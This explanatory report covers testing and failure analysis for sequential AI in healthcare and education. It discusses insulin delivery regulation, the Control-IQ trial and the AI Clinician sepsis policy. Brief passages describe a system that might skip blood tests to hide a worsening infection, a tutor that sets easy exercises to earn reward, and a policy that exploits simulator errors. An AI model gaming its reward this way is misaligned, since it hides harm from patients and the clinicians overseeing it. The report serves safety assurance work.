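# Requirements for deploying AI in education and healthcare: out-of-distribution testing and systematic failure analysis

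## Sequential AI systems, distribution shift and the two requirements

A sequential AI system makes repeated decisions about the same person or process, and each decision affects later ones. A program that sets a patient's drug dose every hour is sequential, because the dose at noon changes the blood pressure that the program reads at one o'clock. A program that looks at one X-ray and reports a fracture is not, because it makes only one decision per case. Before a hospital or school relies on a sequential system, it needs evidence that the system will work for people and in places its developers never saw, and some account of what happens when it fails. Out-of-distribution testing is meant to provide the evidence by trying the system under conditions unlike those of its development, and systematic failure analysis is meant to provide the account by searching for the ways the system goes wrong.

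Two invented systems serve as examples here. One sets the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient in intensive care, once an hour for about two days. The other is a mathematics tutor that picks a pupil's next exercise, with fifty exercises to a unit. Both are usually described in terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which sequences of actions work best. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) applies these terms to treatment. The *state* is the information the system has at a given moment, such as blood pressure, recent tests and earlier doses, or a pupil's past answers. The *action* is the dose or exercise it chooses. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, such as plus 100 if the patient survives and minus 100 if not. The *policy*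 is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. It need not be learned, so a printed dosing chart is also a policy. The *trajectory* is the full series of states, actions and outcomes for one patient or pupil.

Mistakes can enter at each of these points before any learning starts. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a hospital record may log a drug order rather than its delivery, and that a reward for short stays can favour premature discharge. Riachi and colleagues describe a system that also chooses which tests to run and might skip regular blood tests to avoid evidence of a worsening infection. If its reward counts correct answers, the tutor could similarly set easy exercises.

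### Three sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a system is used under conditions that differ from those it was developed under. The most familiar source is a change of people or site. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs, on 48 measurements that vary during a stay. Depending on the pair, 18 to 29 measurements (37–60%) differed significantly on every summary statistic. Even small differences can be statistically significant in large datasets, so the count is better evidence that differences are widespread than that they matter.

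Conditions also change over time at a single site. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists new clinical protocols, seasons and systematic recording errors among the causes of such changes in hospital data. Changes over time can also affect tutoring systems in schools, many of which rely on knowledge tracing, which estimates what a pupil knows from past answers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) recounts earlier work in which one long-established knowledge tracing method stayed fairly stable from year to year but performed worse when the pupil population changed suddenly.

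A sequential system's own actions cause distribution shift. Suppose the clinicians in the training records usually started the vasopressor late and at a low dose, while the learned policy starts it early and at a high one. By the third hour, the system's patients have reached combinations of dose and blood pressure that are rare in the records, so the policy must choose the next dose based on little data. The further a policy departs from past practice, the more of its decisions are untested. A predictive model must be accurate in a new population, but a policy must also stay accurate, as Zhao puts it, "on the states visited after the new policy changes actions".

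The tutor has the same problem. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang and Baker (2026) ran knowledge-tracing models on newer data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, and found that the models' performance varied with the amount of practice and the type of problem. A tutor that selects exercises therefore also affects how often its estimates of the pupil will be poor.

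In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "distribution shift" for a change in the process that generates the data: the starting states, the observations, the mechanism that executes the policy, the response to an action, or the reward. They class unfamiliar states that a newly learned policy reaches as a gap in data coverage instead. The distinction is useful in practice because, if the hospital has not changed, comparing this year's admissions with last year's will not reveal such a gap, which appears only in the trajectories that the system produces.

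This makes a sequential system harder to test than a one-off classifier, a program that sorts each case into a category and stops. To test a fracture detector, a hospital can store a thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and run every new version on them, because the detector's answers don't change the images. The dosing system can't be tested this way, because the records show only how blood pressure responded to the doses that clinicians chose. Wherever the system would have chosen differently, the rest of the recorded trajectory no longer applies. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from records of decisions made under another, can address this problem only with strong assumptions. A silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases without its output affecting them, is not enough either, because it tests the system only on states that the clinicians' actions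 produced.

A classifier can also cause distribution shift once people act on its output. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical case. A medical centre decides to reserve palliative radiotherapy for patients with long predicted survival, and its model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, and the model now separates short from long survivors better than before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the reverse. A warning of low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis prompts early treatment, which prevents the drop, so the model appears to overestimate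 risk. A change in accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't show by itself whether patients are doing better or worse.

### How errors accumulate

A small error rate per decision adds up over a trajectory. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, a trajectory of *T* steps contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

For *p* = 0.1% and *T* = 50, this is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. If errors are independent and 99.9% of hourly doses are right, about one patient in twenty still gets at least one wrong dose over 50 doses.

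Errors at different steps are seldom independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Errors can correlate by clustering in particular patients. If the average error rate stays at 0.1% per step but all the errors fall on 5% of patients, those patients face a 2% error rate per step and a 64% chance of at least one failure over 50 steps. Yet the share of trajectories with a failure across all patients drops from 4.9% with independent errors to 3.2%.

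One error can also make later errors more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one in language models' step-by-step reasoning. This doesn't change the formula's answer if *p* is the error rate before any error has occurred, but it does increase the number of errors after the first.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case for a system that learns to copy an expert. If the system errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, its total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. This is because a single mistake may take the system into states the expert never visited, where the measured error rate does not apply. With ε = 0.1%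 and *T* = 50, the worst case is 2.5 bad steps per trajectory, compared with an expected 0.05 if the errors stayed isolated.

If the expert could correct any mistake with an extra loss of at most *u*, the bound falls to *uT*ε. Here ε must be the error rate in the states that the system itself reaches, so someone has to measure it while the system acts, in a simulator or under supervision. A slightly high dose is recoverable if the next reading leads to a lower one, but an overdose that causes a stroke is not.

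*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how much recovery can matter. At each step, a clean trajectory has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a trajectory with an error has a 5% chance of irreversible failure. With no recovery, about 10% of trajectories survive 100 steps. If each error has a 25% chance per step of being corrected, about 60% survive. The parameters are illustrative. Because the error rate is the same in both runs, a test that reported only that rate would not show the difference in survival.

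### The two requirements

An out-of-distribution test is a test under specified conditions that differ from those of the development data. To require one is to require several things of the developer:

- a stated operating envelope, meaning the range of people, settings, inputs and actions for which it claims the system is acceptable;
- a list of test conditions that says what differs in each, such as a second hospital, next year's intake, or trajectories that the system's own actions produce;
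- an acceptance criterion, or pass mark, fixed before the test;
- a separate result for every condition.

Separate results for each shift matter because success under one is poor evidence of success under another. Wibowo and colleagues found that learning methods ranked differently depending on which component shifted, both in published benchmarks and in their own small simulated worlds.

A condition can differ from the training data and still lie inside the envelope. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A rare European sign with few training images lies inside the envelope, while a Chinese sign lies outside it. The two cases need different pass criteria. A dosing system for adults has to treat an adult with kidney failure acceptably, even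 if its training data included few such patients. It has to decline to treat a child and call a clinician.

Three other things resemble an out-of-distribution test but cannot replace it. The most common is the held-out test set, which is data that developers keep back from training. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that this set is almost always a random draw from the same collection as the training data. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) states that splitting a dataset at random by pupil measures transfer to new pupils from the same cohort, platform and period. Such a split gives no evidence about another school or next year's class.

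Run-time detection software flags unusual inputs while the system is in use and can trigger a handover to a person. This makes it a valuable safeguard, but as Lohn argues, it gives little information about how the system performs on those inputs. The detector also needs its own pass mark, and Hodge and colleagues recommend stating an acceptable false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". In sequential systems, the detector may have to examine a run of inputs, since an unusual sequence can be made up of readings that each look ordinary.

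An adversarial attack is an input that someone designs to make the system fail, such as instructions hidden in a document that a pupil uploads. Testing against these attacks measures how hard the system is to fool. Inputs can also be unfamiliar without anyone meaning harm, as when the system is used in a new hospital ward or with a new intake of pupils.

Systematic failure analysis is an organized search for how a system fails, for whom, how badly and whether anyone would notice. Analysts start with hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm, such as untreated low blood pressure. For each hazard, they look for trajectories that lead to it, record who is affected and what would have caught the problem, and state what the developer changed or which uses it ruled out. An average error rate measures only how often the system fails. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term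 "distributional concealment" for the resulting problem in healthcare, where systems work well on average but fail for certain groups or hospitals.

Tests of a simulated delivery vehicle show what a targeted search adds to random trials. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) required the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and avoid hitting an obstacle in at least 90% of missions. They argue for judging whole sequences of steps, because safe behaviour is hard to define for a single state and action. A separate verification team then ran random trials and trials that began close to the obstacle.

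| | Required | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle passes in general and fails near the obstacle. The 50% rise in unsafe time supports this conclusion. The goal rates are weaker evidence because the margin of error is about six percentage points either way with 250 trials and about four with 500, so neither the failure at 57.6% nor the pass at 60.8% is conclusive. The limit of 20 steps also appears to apply to every mission, but the test measures the average, and many missions could exceed the limit even with an average of 15.5.

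Failure analysis can trace individual failures to their origin as well as count them. Wang and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents worked together. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages may not apply to hospital wards or classrooms, because a language model did the annotation and the tasks were mostly question answering. Evaluators in those settings can still use the method, which is to identify where the error entered each failed run, how it spread, what contradicted it and whether anyone responded.

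### Standards, regulations and assurance cases

Either requirement could appear in a standard, a regulation or an assurance case. A standard is a technical document that sets an agreed method or level of performance, and organizations follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them to. A regulation is a law that determines who may sell or use a system, on what conditions, and the penalties for a breach. An assurance case, or safety case, concerns one system in one use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Imrie and colleagues adapted, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application and environment.

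Standards often set numerical levels for failure rates. Lohn compares several of them. Aviation's levels run from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk software to one in a billion for the most critical. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, also allows failures to be counted per use, with four levels that run from one failure in ten to one in ten thousand. For a sequential system, the choice of unit can change which level it reaches. A system with a 0.1% failure rate per dose reaches the third of these four levels, but counted per patient over 50 doses, it fails 4.9% of the time and reaches only the lowest. Lohn warns against treating the levels as nothing more than tolerable failure rates, and some software standards reject such figures. Still, if a standard for sequential systems does not specify whether to count failures per step or per trajectory, developers can choose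 whichever makes their system look safer.

The assurance case connects such numbers to a particular hospital or school. It has to specify which hazard each test addresses and justify the claim that the test conditions resemble the place of use. Hodge and colleagues add that the case needs to be approved before deployment and maintained for as long as the system runs. If a hospital adopts a new protocol for low blood pressure, an argument based on the old one needs new evidence, even if the software hasn't changed.

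## Automated insulin delivery: a sequential controller that regulators already authorize

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it every day. Too little can lead within hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can end in unconsciousness. Automated insulin delivery systems take over part of this dosing, making a new decision every few minutes about the same person for years. US regulators already let companies sell them. Most of the evidence that an assurance standard might require therefore exists for these systems, including some on problems not found in testing.

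### The loop and what upsets it

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose. A dosing algorithm compares the reading with a target and sets the next insulin dose, which a pump delivers. Later readings reflect that dose, along with food and exercise. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the recent readings and doses, the action is the amount of insulin, and the policy is the algorithm. Engineers usually write this policy rather than training it with rewards.

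Delays make insulin dosing hard to automate. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose, and insulin takes time to get from the skin into the bloodstream. Once the pump has delivered a dose, the algorithm can't take it back. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) simulated a controller that reacted only to sensor readings. It tended to give too much insulin after a meal and cause hypoglycaemia a few hours later, as researchers had also seen in patients. A controller given advance notice of the meal generally avoided this, though different tuning might have helped the first one.

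That is why many systems are "hybrid" and still ask the user to announce meals. If the user forgets, glucose climbs before the algorithm has given any insulin for the food. Exercise lowers glucose by making insulin work more strongly, so an ordinary dose becomes excessive. Users of Insulet's Omnipod 5 can select an activity setting that cuts delivery and sets a temporary target of 150 mg/dL, according to an FDA summary on the site of the consultancy Innolitics.

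Equipment problems also disrupt the control loop. A sensor error makes the algorithm dose for the wrong glucose level, and a lost connection leaves it with no reading. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 gives no more than a preset background rate until a valid reading arrives. If the tubing is blocked, the insulin that the algorithm orders doesn't reach the body. Unless the pump detects the blockage, the system records the missing insulin as delivered, and an algorithm that counts that insulin as still active will then order less than the patient needs.

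Exercise, sensor error, and a blocked tube each need their own test because they match different components in Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy of distribution shift. Exercise changes the body's response to the controller's actions, sensor error changes the controller's observations, and a blocked tube changes how its policy is carried out.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and unannounced meals among the rare but potentially harmful events that developers can test by simulation. Deliberately causing most of these events in patients would be hard to justify.

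The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. The version that Kovatchev and colleagues describe has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of values for the 26 free parameters in equations that track glucose and insulin through the stomach, gut, liver, blood and tissues. Other models reproduce the errors of three commercial sensors and the delivery of two commercial pumps. The tester chooses the patients, the devices and a schedule of meals, and the algorithm then doses the virtual patients. Unlike hospital records, the simulator can show how a patient's glucose responds to whatever dose the algorithm chooses.

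In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of these controllers. In April it approved a human trial on simulation evidence alone. The developers argued that a large virtual population covers the differences between people better than a small number of animals, and that testing on it is much faster. They had checked that the simulator reproduced the spread in how people respond to a correction dose, glucose traces from children in a clinical trial, and traces from adults in whom researchers had induced moderate hypoglycaemia.

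Kovatchev and colleagues described the decision as acceptance for certain preclinical experiments and said that talk of FDA approval was premature. They considered simulation a prerequisite for clinical trials that could not replace them. Later papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved" anyway.

A simulator can test failures that no ethics committee would allow researchers to cause in people. In one of their experiments, a pump failed by emptying its full reservoir of 300 units at its maximum rate, delivering about six days' insulin for the average virtual adult. In a patient at the 99th percentile of insulin sensitivity, glucose fell from a stable 110 mg/dL to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes. In a patient below the 10th percentile, the same fall took more than two hours. An alarm that relies on someone responding within an hour would therefore be too late for the most sensitive patients.

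The simulator's record on unusual conditions is less reassuring. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019) reports that the developers revised it in 2013 because the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, the hazard a safety test most needs to get right. The FDA had already approved a human trial based on the older version's results. Neither version accounted for time of day. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, added daily variation and extended the valid range from a single meal to a single day.

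Simulators took even longer to include exercise. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) reports that the simulator did not model physical activity, and turns to one by Resalat and colleagues that does. According to the paper, that team built their virtual population from the data of 20 patients and then checked it against virtual twins of the same 20, which is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for other patients.

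Within these limits, testers can specify a shift precisely. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* randomly varied each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity by up to 30% in either direction, on top of the normal daily variation, to test whether a controller could cope with wrong clinical settings. *Multivariate learning framework for long‐term adaptation in the artificial pancreas* tested an algorithm that adjusts itself over months. Its virtual patients could fall ill for up to five days, which changed their insulin sensitivity, but the algorithm received no notice of the illness. Both are out-of-distribution tests with a stated condition and size, but they can't reveal a disturbance that nobody thought to model. Tests with the simulated students that some developers of tutoring systems use have the same limit.

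### What US rules require

In July 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ, the dosing software in its t:slim X2 pump. New types of device fall by default into class III, which requires full premarket approval. In December the FDA put Control-IQ in class II, subject to "special controls", which are conditions written for one type of device. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out these controls, which are now a regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356. Other companies can follow a shorter route if they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under this regulation, the FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) to Medtronic cleared software that acts on predicted low glucose.

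The manufacturer must provide, among other things:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations, with data for each type of insulin or a reason for leaving them out;
- test results showing that treatment stays safe when the controller loses and regains its connection to other devices;
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that the control works in the final design;
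- a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely;
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections;
- a label that rules out use in children, except where evidence shows it is safe for them.

The rule on children is a good model for an operating envelope. A group stays outside the envelope until there is evidence for including it, so a manufacturer gains nothing by leaving children out of its trial. The regulation is much less definite about how well a device must perform. It sets no minimum time in the target glucose range and no maximum rate of hypoglycaemia, but repeatedly requires performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves the thresholds to each review.

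The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a wider group of devices, including anaesthesia machines, ventilators and systems that adjust drug infusions to a patient's blood pressure. It would cover the vasopressor example if the system controlled the pump itself. Because the document is guidance, manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law.

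The guidance sorts hazards by whether they arise from the patient, the device or the user. Patients respond differently from one another, and one patient's response can change as a disease progresses or another drug takes effect. The FDA recommends that manufacturers design disturbances systematically and test the finished device under the worst clinically relevant conditions. If they use virtual patients, they should check the model against data that was not used to build it. The agency also expects manufacturers to generally test a controller with a different model from the one used to design it, so that the test does not share the design's mistakes.

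Suppose a clinical study supports a table of doses that staff apply once an hour, and a company programs a device to apply the same table more often. The FDA recommends that the company consider how the faster updates could affect safety. This recommendation applies directly to sequential systems because more frequent updates change the trajectories even when the rule for each decision stays the same.

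A *fallback mode* is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, a pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the user. The user then needs to know why the mode changed and how much insulin the pump has already given, and needs enough time to act. A handover that looks safe in the design may still fail if the patient is asleep.

Automation can also make people worse at stepping in. The FDA lists complacency, excessive trust in the machine, loss of awareness of the patient's condition, and loss of skill. It also identifies a hazard specific to closed-loop devices, which can hide a patient's deterioration by giving more and more treatment to keep a measurement steady, so that the monitor's alarm never sounds. With the vasopressor, blood pressure would look normal while the dose needed to maintain it kept rising. The FDA therefore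 recommends displaying current and past doses. Where safety depends on the user noticing a problem and intervening, it asks for test results showing that users do so.

For the overall risk management process, the FDA recommends ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, works out how each could harm someone, and estimates the risk from the likelihood and severity of the harm. It compares that risk with criteria set in advance, adds controls where needed, and checks that they work without creating new hazards. It then updates the analysis with information from production and use.

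If an insulin tube is blocked, for example, the pump stops delivering insulin, glucose rises, and ketoacidosis may follow. A pressure sensor can detect some blockages, an alarm can prompt the user to change the tubing, and training can teach the user to check for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 14971 organizes this failure analysis but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can both follow the standard and accept different risks. A regulator who wants a particular level of safety has to specify it separately.

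### The Control-IQ trial

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the main trial of Control-IQ in adolescents and adults. Seven US university centres enrolled 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71. The trial randomly assigned 112 to the closed-loop system and 56 to an insulin pump and glucose sensor without Control-IQ's automatic dosing. All participants completed the six-month trial. The main outcome was the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

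| | Closed loop: before → during | Control: before → during | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in target range | 61% → 71% | 59% → 59% | +11 points (9 to 14) |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 36% → 27% | 38% → 38% | −10 points (−13 to −8) |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.58% → 1.58% | 2.84% → 2.25% | −0.88 points (−1.19 to −0.57) |
| Glycated haemoglobin at six months | 7.40% → 7.06% | 7.40% → 7.39% | −0.33 points (−0.53 to −0.13) |

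The gain in time within the target range is 2.6 hours a day. Glycated haemoglobin, a separate laboratory measure that reflects average glucose over about three months, supports the sensor readings. The analysis also included all the time when the system was not in automatic mode, about 10% for the typical patient. Sequential systems should be scored this way because a controller that performs well only while it is switched on may do little for the patient.

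Evidence on rare harms is weaker. Neither group had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, but the closed-loop group contributed only about 56 patient-years, so the true rate could still be as high as about five per 100 patient-years (the upper 95% confidence limit). In the year before the trial, 5% of that group had at least one severe episode, so the trial can't show that the system prevents them. Brown and colleagues calculated that 123 people would be enough to detect the expected gain in time in range and raised the number to 168 to strengthen the safety assessment, but assessing a rare harm takes far more people than that.

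Most of the failures came from outside the dosing algorithm. One closed-loop patient developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set, which carries insulin into the body, failed. The closed-loop group had 13 other episodes of high glucose or ketones, compared with two in the control group, and the investigators attributed almost all of them to the same kind of fault. They suspect that stricter reporting for an experimental device explains the imbalance, and days with high ketone readings were no more common in the closed-loop group.

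Partway through the trial, the investigators also found a software error that could stop insulin delivery for several hours or cause a wrong dose on restarting. As a precaution, they suspended automatic dosing for 33 patients for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. No serious harm resulted, but no test before the trial had detected the error.

An earlier trial by the same group gives another reason to test the whole system. It ran the same algorithm on a mobile phone and found a gain of only 4.8 percentage points in time in range, less than half the gain in the later trial. The two trials differed in other ways, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap.

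The participants were not typical, since 79% already used a pump and 70% a continuous sensor at the start, well above the usual rates, and all attended specialist centres. However, results were similar in those who had used neither device. Later studies also found improvements. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven randomized trials and found a gain of 11.75 points, though no clear reduction in daytime hypoglycaemia. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 users gained over 10 points and kept the gain for a year. That analysis had no control group and included only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it left out anyone who stopped using the system before then.

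### A failure in the phone app

In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app that lets users view and partly control the t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system restarting it each time. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, each cycle added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down early and stop delivering insulin.

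Tandem began a recall of 85,863 devices in the US on March 18, and the FDA put it in its most serious class. By April 15 there had been 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. That is about one reported injury per 380 devices, but the rate is rough because users may not report every injury and some of the devices may not have had the fault. The first fix was incomplete. In August Tandem warned that batteries might still drain after the update, and it released another version on August 20, more than six months after the faulty one.

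Testing the dosing algorithm on virtual patients would not have found this, because the simulated pump has no phone attached. The federal rule requires tests of what happens when devices lose contact, but here the phone and pump communicated too much. The broader duty to control every hazard covers this case only if someone on the team asks what the app could do to the battery. Once the pump is off, no software fallback remains. The FDA's notice told users to charge the pump before sleeping and to carry another means of taking insulin.

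A standard has to require retesting after a change to any connected part that can interrupt treatment. A company might reasonably retest its controller whenever the dosing software changes, but this fault arrived in an update to a different program.

### How far the parallel goes

Insulin dosing is well suited to assurance. Physiologists have equations, though imperfect ones, for how insulin affects glucose. A sensor shows the effect of a dose soon enough for the controller to correct many of its mistakes, so errors do not accumulate as they do in Ross and colleagues' worst case. The controller also adjusts only the dose of one drug, and engineers can program limits on that dose.

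A learned sepsis policy has less of this help. Blood pressure responds within minutes, but survival may depend on events days later and on organs that the dose affects indirectly. An AI tutor has even less. A correct answer now is weak evidence of what the pupil will remember in a month, and no equation for learning has been checked in the way the glucose model has. A simulator for sepsis or tutoring would need its own evidence before anyone used its results in place of trials.

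*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the dosing policy, with a limiter on insulin doses. The experiment used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children from an open-source version of the Virginia–Padova simulator. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, and the test will count those exploits as successes. The FDA's preference for separate design and evaluation models therefore matters more for a learned policy than for a hand-written one.

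Other parts of the insulin rules, such as a cap on the total dose, a fallback mode and a log of every command, apply with little change whether engineers wrote the policy or a program learned it. In the 2023 guidance, the agency asks only that a manufacturer using machine learning describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, and then discuss the test plan with the agency.

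## The AI Clinician: testing a learned sepsis treatment policy without treating patients

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, many patients need intravenous fluids and vasopressors to keep blood flowing to their organs, but clinicians disagree about how much of each to give and when. No sepsis simulator is nearly as well supported as the insulin simulators, so researchers have evaluated programs that learn these doses mostly by using records of patients whom clinicians had already treated.

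The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends doses, whereas a sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may have the condition.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The training data came from 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units at one teaching hospital in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and doses received. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had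 died. There were no other rewards, so the policy got no direct credit for restoring blood pressure.

The team then counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action. An algorithm used the resulting probabilities to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state. The team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy would not recommend treatments clinicians had rarely tried.

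The researchers built 500 versions of the policy from different clusterings, kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US units. There the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and would have had patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

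That is an unusually broad external validation. But no patient in either database had been treated under the policy, so the figure of 84.5 was calculated rather than observed.

### Off-policy evaluation, step by step

The calculation uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. It has three steps. The evaluator first estimates how often clinicians chose each action in each state. For every recorded patient, the evaluator then divides the new policy's probability of each action by the clinicians' probability and multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. The last step is to multiply each patient's reward by the resulting weight and take the average. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give the formula in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*:

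*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

Here *N* is the number of patients, *R*ᵢ is the reward for patient *i*, π is the new policy and *b* is the clinicians' policy.

Suppose 160 patients each receive two doses, and clinicians choose the high dose a quarter of the time at each step. The new policy always chooses the high dose. A patient who received two high doses has a weight of (1/0.25) × (1/0.25) = 16, and everyone else has a weight of zero. About ten patients will have received two high doses. If seven of them survive and three die, the estimate is 16 × (700 − 300) / 160 = 40, the value of a policy under which 70% of patients survive. The outcomes of the other 150 patients don't affect the estimate. If one more of the ten had died, it would have been 20.

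The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an estimate of about the same precision. A common formula for it is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives ten in this example. The effective sample size shrinks quickly as trajectories get longer. Even if clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time at each step, only 5.5% of patients will match it at all 13 steps.

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on data from the same Boston hospital, also with 750 states and 25 actions. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that chose the clinicians' most common action in every state matched only 167 patients, so most patients are lost because trajectories are long and clinicians' choices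 vary.

Komorowski and colleagues divided by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. They also treated the policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, so that no patient had a weight of exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, a single mismatch still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. A standard based only on the number of patients with non-zero weights would not detect this.

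Confounding would remain a problem even with a larger sample. The weights correct for the clinicians' choices only if the state includes everything that affected both the choice and the outcome. Suppose two patients fall into the same state, but one looks much sicker at the bedside in a way the record doesn't capture. The clinician gives that patient a higher dose, the patient dies, and the calculation treats the death as evidence against the higher dose. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that they do.

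Rarely used actions cause a related error. In experiments, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were almost no records of how such patients fared with minimal treatment, so the algorithm rated it above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

### What the critics found, and the replies

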